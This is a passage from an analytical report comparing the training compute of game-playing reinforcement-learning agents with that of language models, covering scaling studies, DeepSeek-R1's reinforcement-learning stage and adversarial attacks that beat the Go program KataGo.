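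The ratio in the third row is smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move might suggest, because learning added much more to Swift's compute per decision. Swift ran its networks once per decision, and learning added the equivalent of about 30 more runs, assuming ten passes through the data. For AlphaGo Zero, learning added the equivalent of only about three more runs per move. If Swift made a single pass through its data, the ratio would be about 400 and the overall gap eight times larger.

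AlphaGo Zero also played far beyond human level, whereas Swift won 15 of 25 races. AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run had already produced a superhuman player, so it is a fairer comparison. Using it lowers the ratio to about 8 × 10^7.

The designers' contribution doesn't have its own row because it affects the factors in the other rows. Kaufmann and colleagues could use a tiny policy because other software had already turned camera images into a position and speed. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the exact board and the rules, so its network didn't have to learn to interpret images either, but it had to evaluate positions without any guidance on what makes one good.

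Experiments on single systems suggest roughly how much training compute such help saves. Shaped rewards reduced it by a factor of about 10 in one-against-one Dota, and Go-specific techniques reduced KataGo's by a factor of about 2.6. SkyDreamer, which gets no position estimate, took 16 to 260 times Swift's hardware-time figure. None of these differences comes close to a factor of a billion on its own.

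Multiplying the factors gives the right total, but changing one factor can affect the others. A larger network often needs less practice to reach the same level, and a weaker search gives the network worse moves to imitate.

### How strength grows with compute

The six systems differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how extra compute affects performance. Several researchers have instead varied the compute for one algorithm on one task.

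*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The board can be any size, so the experiment could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the compute. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with different network depths, network widths and training lengths. The agents then played each other, and the best of them played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

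Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. Perfect play took seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. From 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 there are six steps:

7^6 ≈ 118,000

The rules and the algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the size of the problem alone can change the compute needed by five orders of magnitude. Strength also rose smoothly, without a jump that might mark the discovery of a key idea. Jones cautions that this smoothness could be peculiar to Hex.

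Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. They varied the width of the network from 4 to 256 units per layer and repeated each training run six times. For agents with well-chosen network sizes, the expected score of agent A against agent B depends only on how much compute each used:

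A's expected score = 1 / (1 + (B's compute / A's compute)^0.55)

Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grew as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, although a Connect Four player has at most seven possible moves and a Pentago player can have up to 288. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute adds 220 Elo points, so an agent with ten times its opponent's compute should score 78 per cent. This gain is less than half of what Jones found. Neumann and Gros can't explain the difference, but they point out that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider.

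Neumann and Gros also found that the best number of weights for a network grew as compute to the power of 0.62 or 0.63, so with 100 times the compute, the best network was about 18 times as large. When they extended this trend to AlphaGo Zero, its network was far smaller than the trend predicted. They suggest that DeepMind might have trained a stronger player in the same time with up to 100 times as many weights.

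That suggestion is probably too strong. Neumann and Gros's networks use each weight once per evaluation, while AlphaGo Zero's uses each weight 361 times. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore does 361 times as much arithmetic per evaluation as its weight count implies, which is more than enough to close a hundredfold gap. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that the different type of network could matter, and that Go is a much larger game than either of the two they studied.

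### Tasks without an opponent

Elo needs two players, so the natural measure in a single-player game is the score, which can rise unevenly with skill. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game in which an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20.

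They therefore measured performance in compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the least compute with which any network in the same family reaches the same score. They tested this measure on three simple video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. In each case it followed a power law in the size of the network (N) and the number of decisions (E):

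I^(−β) = (a/N)^p + (b/E)^q

I is intrinsic performance, and the other letters are constants fitted to each task. Either term can limit the agent's performance. More practice stops helping if the network is too small, and a larger network stops helping if the agent has had too little practice.

The best network size grew in proportion to compute raised to a power between 0.40 and 0.65 for the video games and about 0.76 for Dota 2. The exponent for language models is about 0.5, so the rate of growth isn't clearly different. But for the same compute, the best networks for the video games and Dota 2 were smaller than those for language models, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and more of the compute went into practice.

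Hilton and colleagues' results on the digit task suggest why. They varied how far ahead the agent had to look when working out which action had earned a reward. The number of decisions needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy rose roughly linearly with this horizon, because a long horizon makes the agent credit many actions unrelated to the result. A network of a given size also needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task with the shortest horizon. The horizon is one plausible reason for that difference, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

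Their formula extends to the cost of the simulator, which they express as the number of weights in a network that would cost as much to run:

total cost ∝ (network size + simulator cost) × decisions

Using a network that needs much less compute than the simulator is usually wasteful, because a larger network would make better use of each simulated step. Sophy may have been an example. Running its policy once took 2.8 × 10^7 FLOP, while the PlayStations could perform up to 9 × 10^9 FLOP per decision. But nobody knows how much of that capacity the game used, and Sophy also learned repeatedly from stored experience, which provided some of the same benefit as a larger network.

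### Newer measurements

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) adapted Elo to single-player games by running every agent on the same 1,024 test levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win. They then fitted a line to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and checked its predictions on larger runs.

The two games were StarPilot, which the agent sees as images, and Craftax, an exploration game with enemies and dungeons, which it receives as symbols. At 10^18 FLOP, the predictions for both games were within about 45 Elo points of the best results. At 10^19, about twice Sophy's total, both agents scored about 80 points below the predictions. Two results are too few to show whether the trend was beginning to flatten. The Craftax agent still scored 54.0 per cent on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6, although it trained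 on 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

| Task | Elo points per tenfold compute | Expected score with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 78% |
| StarPilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 241 | 80% |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 224 | 78% |

The last three rows are similar, but this may be a coincidence, since the single-player Elo is based on comparing scores rather than on games between opponents. An agent 400 Elo points weaker, which would score 9 per cent against the stronger one, needs about 6 times less training compute at the Hex rate and about 66 times less at the Connect Four rate. Some of the spread between the six totals therefore reflects how far each developer went past the level of the best humans.

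Progress isn't always this regular. In Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one as compute rose from 10^14 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP, then fell behind again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were forgetting how to fight as they learned to enter the dungeon. Replacing one skill with another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames for the same compute. The researchers doubt a single law covers every environment.

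Reinforcement learning for language models shows similar curves over a shorter range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits two formulas to this training, one in which performance levels off and one in which it keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both predicted results in mathematics reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but did worse in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

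### Trading training for search

An agent can also play better by searching more positions before each move, and training totals don't count this extra search. Jones tested trained Hex agents searching 1 to 512 positions per move. On the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search.

Jones was surprised that computation during training and computation during play could so easily substitute for each other, because far less had seemed to be needed during play. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve the network's moves for every position that might arise.

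AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on search, which added about 2,100 Elo points to its 40-day version. If training could replace search at the same rate in Go as in Hex, replacing a 1,600-position search would take about 500 times as much training compute. If each tenfold increase in training added 500 Elo points, as in Hex, gaining 2,100 points would take about 16,000 times as much. These results differ by a factor of 30, so neither is a usable estimate, but both imply that a Go agent playing at full strength without search would have needed far more training compute. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, Sophy and Swift all act without search, so all their skill had to come from training.

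The trade-off between training compute and compute per move also affects how large a network should be. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents a fixed amount of compute per move, so larger networks could search fewer positions. Strength rose with network size at first, then stopped following that trend. A player with a time limit may therefore do better with a smaller network than one chosen on the basis of training compute alone.

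Jones suggests a simple model of why compute helps. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute then wins two games in three, which is close to what happened in Hex. The model implies a gain of exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same figure as a benchmark for language-model agents, because an agent gains this much by making independent attempts and keeping the best. An agent that gains less would do better to start afresh than to keep working on one attempt.

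### Is physical control cheaper than strategy?

Sophy and Swift, which both race vehicles, used the least training compute of the systems in the table. Both had unusually compact inputs and received rewards many times a second. Either could explain the low totals, which therefore don't establish that controlling a body takes less compute than planning a campaign.

Hex is evidence that learning strategy does not inherently require a lot of compute. By Jones's fitted line, training an agent to play perfectly on a 9 × 9 board takes about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of Sophy's total. The game is purely strategic and gives a reward only at the end, but training took little compute because the board was small.

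Reflex games can also require a lot of compute. MuZero used about 80 times as much compute on one Atari game as Sophy used to learn to race, although many Atari games depend more on timing than on long plans. Zheng and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison because they used the same learning algorithm in both games. At 10^18 FLOP, the best StarPilot agent used 14 times as much compute per frame as the best Craftax agent. StarPilot is the simpler game, but its agent had to interpret images. The two agents also had different kinds of network, so the inputs may not explain the whole difference.

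Changing only the inputs to a vehicle's policy has a limited effect on how much training it needs. Learning from images took the generalist drone racer nine times as long as learning from known positions, and Sony AI's camera-driven cars used at most a few times as much compute as Sophy. Compact inputs alone therefore can't explain the 3,000-fold difference in compute between Sophy and Rerun. Frequent rewards and a short horizon probably explain more of it. In Sophy's training, a reward 30 seconds away counted for only 4 per cent of its full value, while a Dota team may wait half an hour to learn whether an early choice helped.

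Small networks in robotics also have a technical cause. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, note that control agents which receive measured states usually have only a few layers, partly because enlarging the network often makes training break down. They used newer designs that avoid this on simulated robots, including humanoids, and varied both the width of the network and the number of updates per step of practice. For the same compute, increasing only the updates took on average 26 per cent more practice to reach a given performance than combining the two according to their fitted formula, and enlarging only the network took 11 per cent more. On some tasks, a larger network helped the agent start learning at all. Harder control problems can therefore use more compute, so the size of Swift's network (43,000 weights) does not indicate how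 large a network a humanoid needs.

Differences in inputs, rewards and problem size seem to explain the six totals better than any general advantage of physical control. The evidence can't settle the question, because a short delay between action and result may be part of what makes racing a control problem. A driver finds out within seconds whether a corner went well, while a robot tidying a house may not find out for an hour whether it succeeded, and none of the six systems attempted a task with such a long delay.

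## Training compute of language models, then and now

AlphaGo Zero used about 40,000 times as much training compute as the original Transformer, a translation model that Google had published four months earlier. By 2025, the largest known language model had used about 1,700 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Four of the six systems used little compute only in comparison with language models released years later. The other two, Sophy and Swift, used little by the standards of any of these years.

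### Language models of the same years

A Transformer uses each of its weights about once per token, so at two FLOP per weight the operation-counting formula becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

(This and the other calculations in this section are own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

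Training compute is harder to estimate for earlier models. Google trained BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, on a million batches of 256 passages each. If every passage had been the maximum 512 tokens long, the total would be 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Most passages were shorter, so the true figure may be a third of that. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of text, or very roughly 10 billion tokens. OpenAI didn't publish the number of passes through the text, but ten to twenty would take 9 × 10^20 to 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

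The table pairs each language model with a game agent from about the same time. The Transformer's total comes from a worked example by Epoch AI, and the total for Meena, Google's chatbot, comes from Lyzhov.

| Language model | FLOP | Game agent | FLOP | Agent's compute as a multiple of the language model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | 7 × 10^18 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3 × 10^23 | 43,000 |
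| BERT, October 2018 | 0.9 to 2.7 × 10^20 | OpenAI Five at The International, August 2018 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 44 to 130 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^21 | OpenAI Five against OG, April 2019 | 9 × 10^22 | 50 to 100 |
| Meena, January 2020 | 1.8 × 10^23 | AlphaStar, October 2019 | 2 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.2 × 10^23 | AlphaStar, October 2019 | 2 × 10^23 | 0.6 |

Until the end of 2019, the largest game agents took far more compute to train than the best-known language models. Language models caught up within about a year with GPT-3, which took roughly 200 to 350 times as much compute as GPT-2.

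The safest conclusion is that GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero took about the same amount of training compute, because the differences between them are within the margin of error. Epoch AI's 2022 study credits Lyzhov with finding that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much. He evidently put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, because he calls AlphaStar's 2.02 × 10^23 "about the same". With the lower figure of 1.5 × 10^23, based on OpenAI's survey, GPT-3 took about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. With the operation count of 3.3 × 10^23, AlphaGo Zero took slightly more than GPT-3.

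Sophy and Swift used little training compute for their time. According to Epoch AI's fitted trend, a typical notable system in early 2022 took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 4,000 times as much as one Sophy training run. Sophy used slightly less than the Transformer had five years earlier, and Swift used far less than either.

### The "AI and Compute" trend and its revisions

OpenAI's *AI and compute* found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold each year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI attributed most of the faster growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It named AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero as the most visible example of this parallelism. Self-play suits parallel computing because thousands of independent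 games can run at once.

AlphaGo Zero used the most compute of any system on OpenAI's chart of training compute, so a game agent strongly influenced the trend that people later applied to AI in general. OpenAI expected cost and limits on chip efficiency to slow the growth eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident of a slowdown in the short term.

Growth in training compute had slowed by 2021. Lyzhov added later models to OpenAI's chart and found that compute had doubled less than once in the three years from 2018, after doubling around ten times in the three years before. He estimated that staying on the trend would have required a training run with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

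Epoch AI's 2022 study explained the conflict by separating large corporate projects from ordinary systems. The training compute of ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, without interruption, while that of the large projects doubled about every ten months. OpenAI and Lyzhov had each fitted a single trend to a small sample, and OpenAI's trend was steep partly because its sample began with ordinary systems and ended with large projects. Epoch AI had data on only 16 to 19 large systems and says their slower growth might be noise.

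| Source | What it measured | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *AI and compute* | Largest runs, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs, 2018 to 2021 | More than 2 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 study | Ordinary systems, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2022 study | Large projects, late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, current figure | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months |

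The last row comes from Epoch AI's page of key trends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate over a longer period, with compute for the most notable models growing 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or doubling about every six months.

Lyzhov was right that growth in training compute had paused, but it soon resumed. The record for training compute barely moved between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, then rose about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Nearly all of the gap between the game agents and today's language models opened in those five years.

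### The largest models since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 3 about 4.6 × 10^26. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26. Grok 4 is the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its research, at about 5 × 10^26. The table shows how many times more compute each of these models took than the six systems:

| System | FLOP | GPT-4 | Grok 3 | Grok 4 |
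|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 3 × 10^23 | 67 | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| AlphaStar | 2 × 10^23 | 100 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| OpenAI Five | 9 × 10^22 | 220 | 5,100 | 5,600 |
| MuZero, Go | 3.5 × 10^22 | 570 | 13,000 | 14,000 |
| MuZero, one Atari game | 4.5 × 10^20 | 44,000 | 1 million | 1.1 million |
| Sophy | 5.5 × 10^18 | 3.6 million | 84 million | 91 million |
| Swift | 3 × 10^14 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion |

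Grok 4 took about 28,000 times as much compute as Rerun, which is the fairer comparison for OpenAI Five.

The language-model figures are less certain than most of those for the game agents, because developers now publish much less about training. Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores when it lacks other information. Such estimates can't show how much compute a given level of skill requires, because they already assume a relationship between compute and skill. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the figure speculative. According to Our World in Data, figures with that label could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, so the true total could be anywhere between about 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

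There seems to be no reliable public estimate of training compute for any of the leading models of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the model with the largest known training run. Two rough figures give an idea of how much the record may have grown since.

One estimate comes from Vladimir Nesov's online post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, which uses chip and memory specifications to work out how large a model companies could train and run each year. Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model and guesses that this is "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the figure.

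The other is a hardware-time estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training used 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days, though it gives no source for the duration. If these were NVIDIA GB200 chips, which can do about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers:

90 days, 30% utilisation: 100,000 × 90 × 86,400 s × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP

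120 days, 40% utilisation: 100,000 × 120 × 86,400 s × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP

Training with 8-bit numbers could double both estimates, so a reasonable range for Astra is 6 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,000 to 7,000 times AlphaGo Zero's total. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Both estimates are below that, but they are too uncertain to show that growth has slowed.

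### Reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1

These totals include both pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it, while a game agent's total is almost all reinforcement learning. Comparing only the reinforcement learning shows how much compute each kind of system used for trial-and-error learning.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3, a language model it had already pretrained, to produce R1-Zero. Most of the tasks had answers that a program could check. In mathematics, for instance, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

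The learning algorithm is a relative of the one behind OpenAI Five. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, typically 16, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. Before rescaling, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The group average replaces a value network, so no compute is needed to train one.

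R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore used it to help produce cleaner examples, trained V3 on those, and applied further reinforcement learning to make R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, gives the GPU time for each stage, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives it for V3's pretraining:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | GPU time relative to pretraining |
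|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,660,000 | $5.3 million | 100% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |

The last three rows add up to 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. News reports often gave $294,000 as the cost of training R1, but The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out that this figure excludes the much larger cost of V3.

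Pretraining is easy to convert into FLOP. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The H800 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so this implies a utilisation of about 35 per cent. For the later stages, a hardware-time estimate at 30 per cent gives:

147,000 × 3,600 s × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

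That is probably too high. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A rough operation count for R1-Zero shows how much this could matter. DeepSeek trained a smaller model in the same way with 512 answers per step, and its charts follow R1-Zero past step 8,000. The mathematics examples it later collected averaged about 6,000 tokens. For each token, the model needs 2 FLOP per weight to write it and 6 to learn from it. Another 2 go to a reference copy of the model, which keeps training from drifting too far. With 10,000 steps:

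10 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 512 × 10,000 × 6,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The hardware-time figure for R1-Zero alone is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, ten times the operation count. The operation count would imply a utilisation of only 3 per cent. It is probably somewhat low, because it leaves out the extra arithmetic that long answers require and is based on guesses about the number of steps and tokens. If the other stages ran at similar efficiency, everything after pretraining took between 1.6 × 10^22 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

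| Training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Rerun | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-R1, everything after pretraining | 1.6 × 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^23 |
| OpenAI Five | 9 × 10^22 |
| AlphaStar, whole league | 2 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-R1, including pretraining | 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24 |

Turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about as much compute as training a leading game agent in 2019. When both are estimated from hardware time, this step took about 80 per cent as much compute as all of AlphaStar's training. DeepSeek needed an eleventh as many chip-hours because each of its chips was about eight times as fast. With pretraining included, R1 took about 17 times as much compute as AlphaStar and 38 times as much as OpenAI Five.

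R1 is an imperfect stand-in for a language-model agent because most of its training problems called for one long answer rather than a series of actions with results to react to. DeepSeek also says it had very little reinforcement-learning data for software engineering. Training on long tasks would take more compute for each reward, because the model has to finish the task before anyone can score it.

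### How large the stage has become

DeepSeek is unusual in having published figures, and little is known about later models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. This is evidently a ratio of GPU-hours, since 100,000 divided by 2.66 million gives about the same figure. If the chips did less arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning, as the operation count suggests, its share of the FLOP was smaller, perhaps below 1 per cent.

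Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Without a starting amount for either increase, reinforcement learning's share of training compute remains unknown. There is no evidence that o1's reinforcement learning was as large relative to pretraining as R1-Zero's, but if it was, a tenfold increase would have brought it to more than a third of the pretraining compute.

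The difference between Epoch AI's totals for Grok 3 and Grok 4 doesn't help either, because it is much smaller than the error in each estimate. But Grok 4's total is so large that even a tiny share would exceed the game agents:

2 × 10^23 / 5 × 10^26 = 0.04%

If more than 0.04 per cent of Grok 4's training compute went to reinforcement learning, that stage used more compute than training AlphaStar's whole league. At 1 per cent, it would have used 25 times as much. Recent language models have therefore almost certainly overtaken game-playing agents in reinforcement learning compute as well.

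Research runs have also grown. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 8 billion weights. That run took as much GPU time as R1-Zero, on faster chips.

They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

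R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, and M is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, a model starts at 30 per cent with a ceiling of 60 per cent, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 45 per cent after 10,000 GPU-hours and about 57 per cent after 100,000. Another tenfold increase in compute raises it only to 59.7 per cent.

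Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and predicted the rest closely. The curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so more reinforcement learning of the same kind eventually stops improving performance. Better methods or a larger pretrained model can raise the ceiling. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent.

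### Why the whole agent isn't cheap

Turning a language model into a capable reasoner may take only a few per cent of the GPU time, but this second stage of training depends heavily on the first, so the agent's training compute includes both.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing about which to prefer. R1-Zero avoided this problem because V3 was already good at mathematics. Early in training, R1-Zero solved about 55 per cent of the hardest problems in a standard test set, and training raised that to about 90 per cent. A model that succeeded once in a million attempts would find a right answer in only about one group in 60,000, so it would need far more attempts before training could reinforce anything.

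AlphaStar also depended on earlier learning, but with the proportions reversed. Its imitation of human games probably took about 1 per cent of the compute, yet agents trained without human data learned almost nothing useful in DeepMind's test. A stage's share of compute is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributes to the result.

More pretraining also reduces the reinforcement learning needed afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, highlights a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which a much larger pretrained model matched and then surpassed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A small reinforcement-learning stage can therefore indicate a large pretraining stage. The reduction in GPU-hours is also a poor guide to total compute, because the larger model took more compute to pretrain.

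Counting all of V3's pretraining compute toward a single agent arguably overstates what that agent required, because the agent may never use much of what pretraining teaches, and one pretrained model can serve as the base for many agents. DeepSeek used V3 for both R1-Zero and R1, while DeepMind had to train MuZero separately for every Atari game.

The compute needed to reproduce R1 depends on whether the developer already has a pretrained model. A developer starting from nothing would have needed about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times AlphaGo Zero's total. A developer that already had a pretrained model of V3's quality would have needed at most 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP of additional compute. If pretraining is excluded, a language-model agent can therefore be trained with about as much compute as the game agents of 2019.

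## How strong the agents' goal pursuit was

The six agents pursued their goals strongly against opponents who played normally. Several coped badly with situations outside their training, and none could pursue a different goal without retraining. Their results therefore support the first part of the claim (that the agents pursued goals strongly) much better than the third (that agency in general takes little compute).

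### Four properties

The table gives scores for each system on four separate properties. The scores are my own judgement, based on results from the earlier sections. "Range of goals" means what a single trained agent could do, not what its training method could do.

| System | Success against resistance | Length of action sequence | Recovery from the unexpected | Range of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
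| AlphaGo Zero | High: 89–11 against a program that had beaten professionals 60–0 | High: about 100 moves of its own per game | Doubtful: similar programs fall into simple traps | Low: Go only |
| MuZero | High in board games | Mixed: whole games of Go, but 0 points in Montezuma's Revenge | Little tested | Low: one game per agent |
| OpenAI Five | High: won 99.4% of public games | High: about 20,000 decisions per hero | Medium: 29 of 3,193 teams beat it, one of them ten times | Low: Dota 2 with 17 of 117 heroes |
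| AlphaStar | Medium: above 99.8% of ranked players, but below the best | High: about 1,600 decisions | Medium: beat strangers online, but professionals saw weaknesses | Low: one race per agent |
| Sophy | High: 104–52 against four top players | Medium: about 1,900 decisions per lap at Sarthe | Medium: won one race after falling to last place | Low: one car on one track |
| Swift | Medium: won 15 of 25 races | Low: about 1,700 decisions, but in 17 seconds | Low: couldn't resume after a crash | Low: one track |

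The delay between a choice and its result is a better measure of how long an agent pursues a goal than the number of decisions it makes. Swift makes 17 times as many decisions in a race as AlphaGo Zero makes in a game of Go, but only because it chooses 100 times a second. OpenAI Five ranks highest when measured by delay, because early choices in Dota 2 can take half an hour to produce results.

Tasks also differ in how much an opponent can hinder the agent. A Go opponent responds to every move, whereas Swift's rivals could do little to slow it down except collide with it, so its races were close to time trials.

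The agents look weakest at recovery. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a human pilot can crash at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works, but Swift's training didn't cover this. Human pilots also cope with changes in lighting, which can make Swift's gate detector fail because the track no longer looks as it did in the training images.

Sophy's weakness was judging when to overtake. Wurman and colleagues report that it took the first chance to overtake on a straight, even when that left its opponent enough room to use the slipstream and retake the position. It also fought to get past cars that were about to serve a time penalty, instead of waiting for them to slow down as a patient driver would.

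OpenAI Five trained with a small pool of heroes and was slow to master new ones, even though, like an experienced human player, it had already learned the map, the items and the opponents. This suggests that much of its skill was specific to the heroes it had trained with.

### Go programs with a blind spot

The best-studied weakness is in KataGo, an open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes attackers trained only to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but couldn't see the weights, and during the game it could only place stones or pass.

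One attacker learned to beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker took one corner and left some stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, and so did the attacker. Under the computer rules KataGo used, an area with enemy stones in it earns no points, so KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute.

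That trick depends on a technicality, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained another attacker. This attacker exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to save it in time.

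The ring attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when it ran 4,096 simulations per move. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of its games with ten million simulations per move.

The attackers play Go so badly that even amateurs beat them. Finding the ring attack took up to 14 per cent of the training compute of the KataGo version it beat. That is up to 2,100 GPU-days, about four times as much as KataGo's original 19-day run (own arithmetic). But human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

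Nobody outside DeepMind can test AlphaGo Zero itself. The closest evidence comes from Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares their work with its own. The attacker won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search, and 65 per cent when the replica ran 800 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, so it probably had similar weaknesses.

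### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of practice games from positions that contained the trap. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then trained that attacker further, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence had taken, and raised its win rate to 92 per cent.

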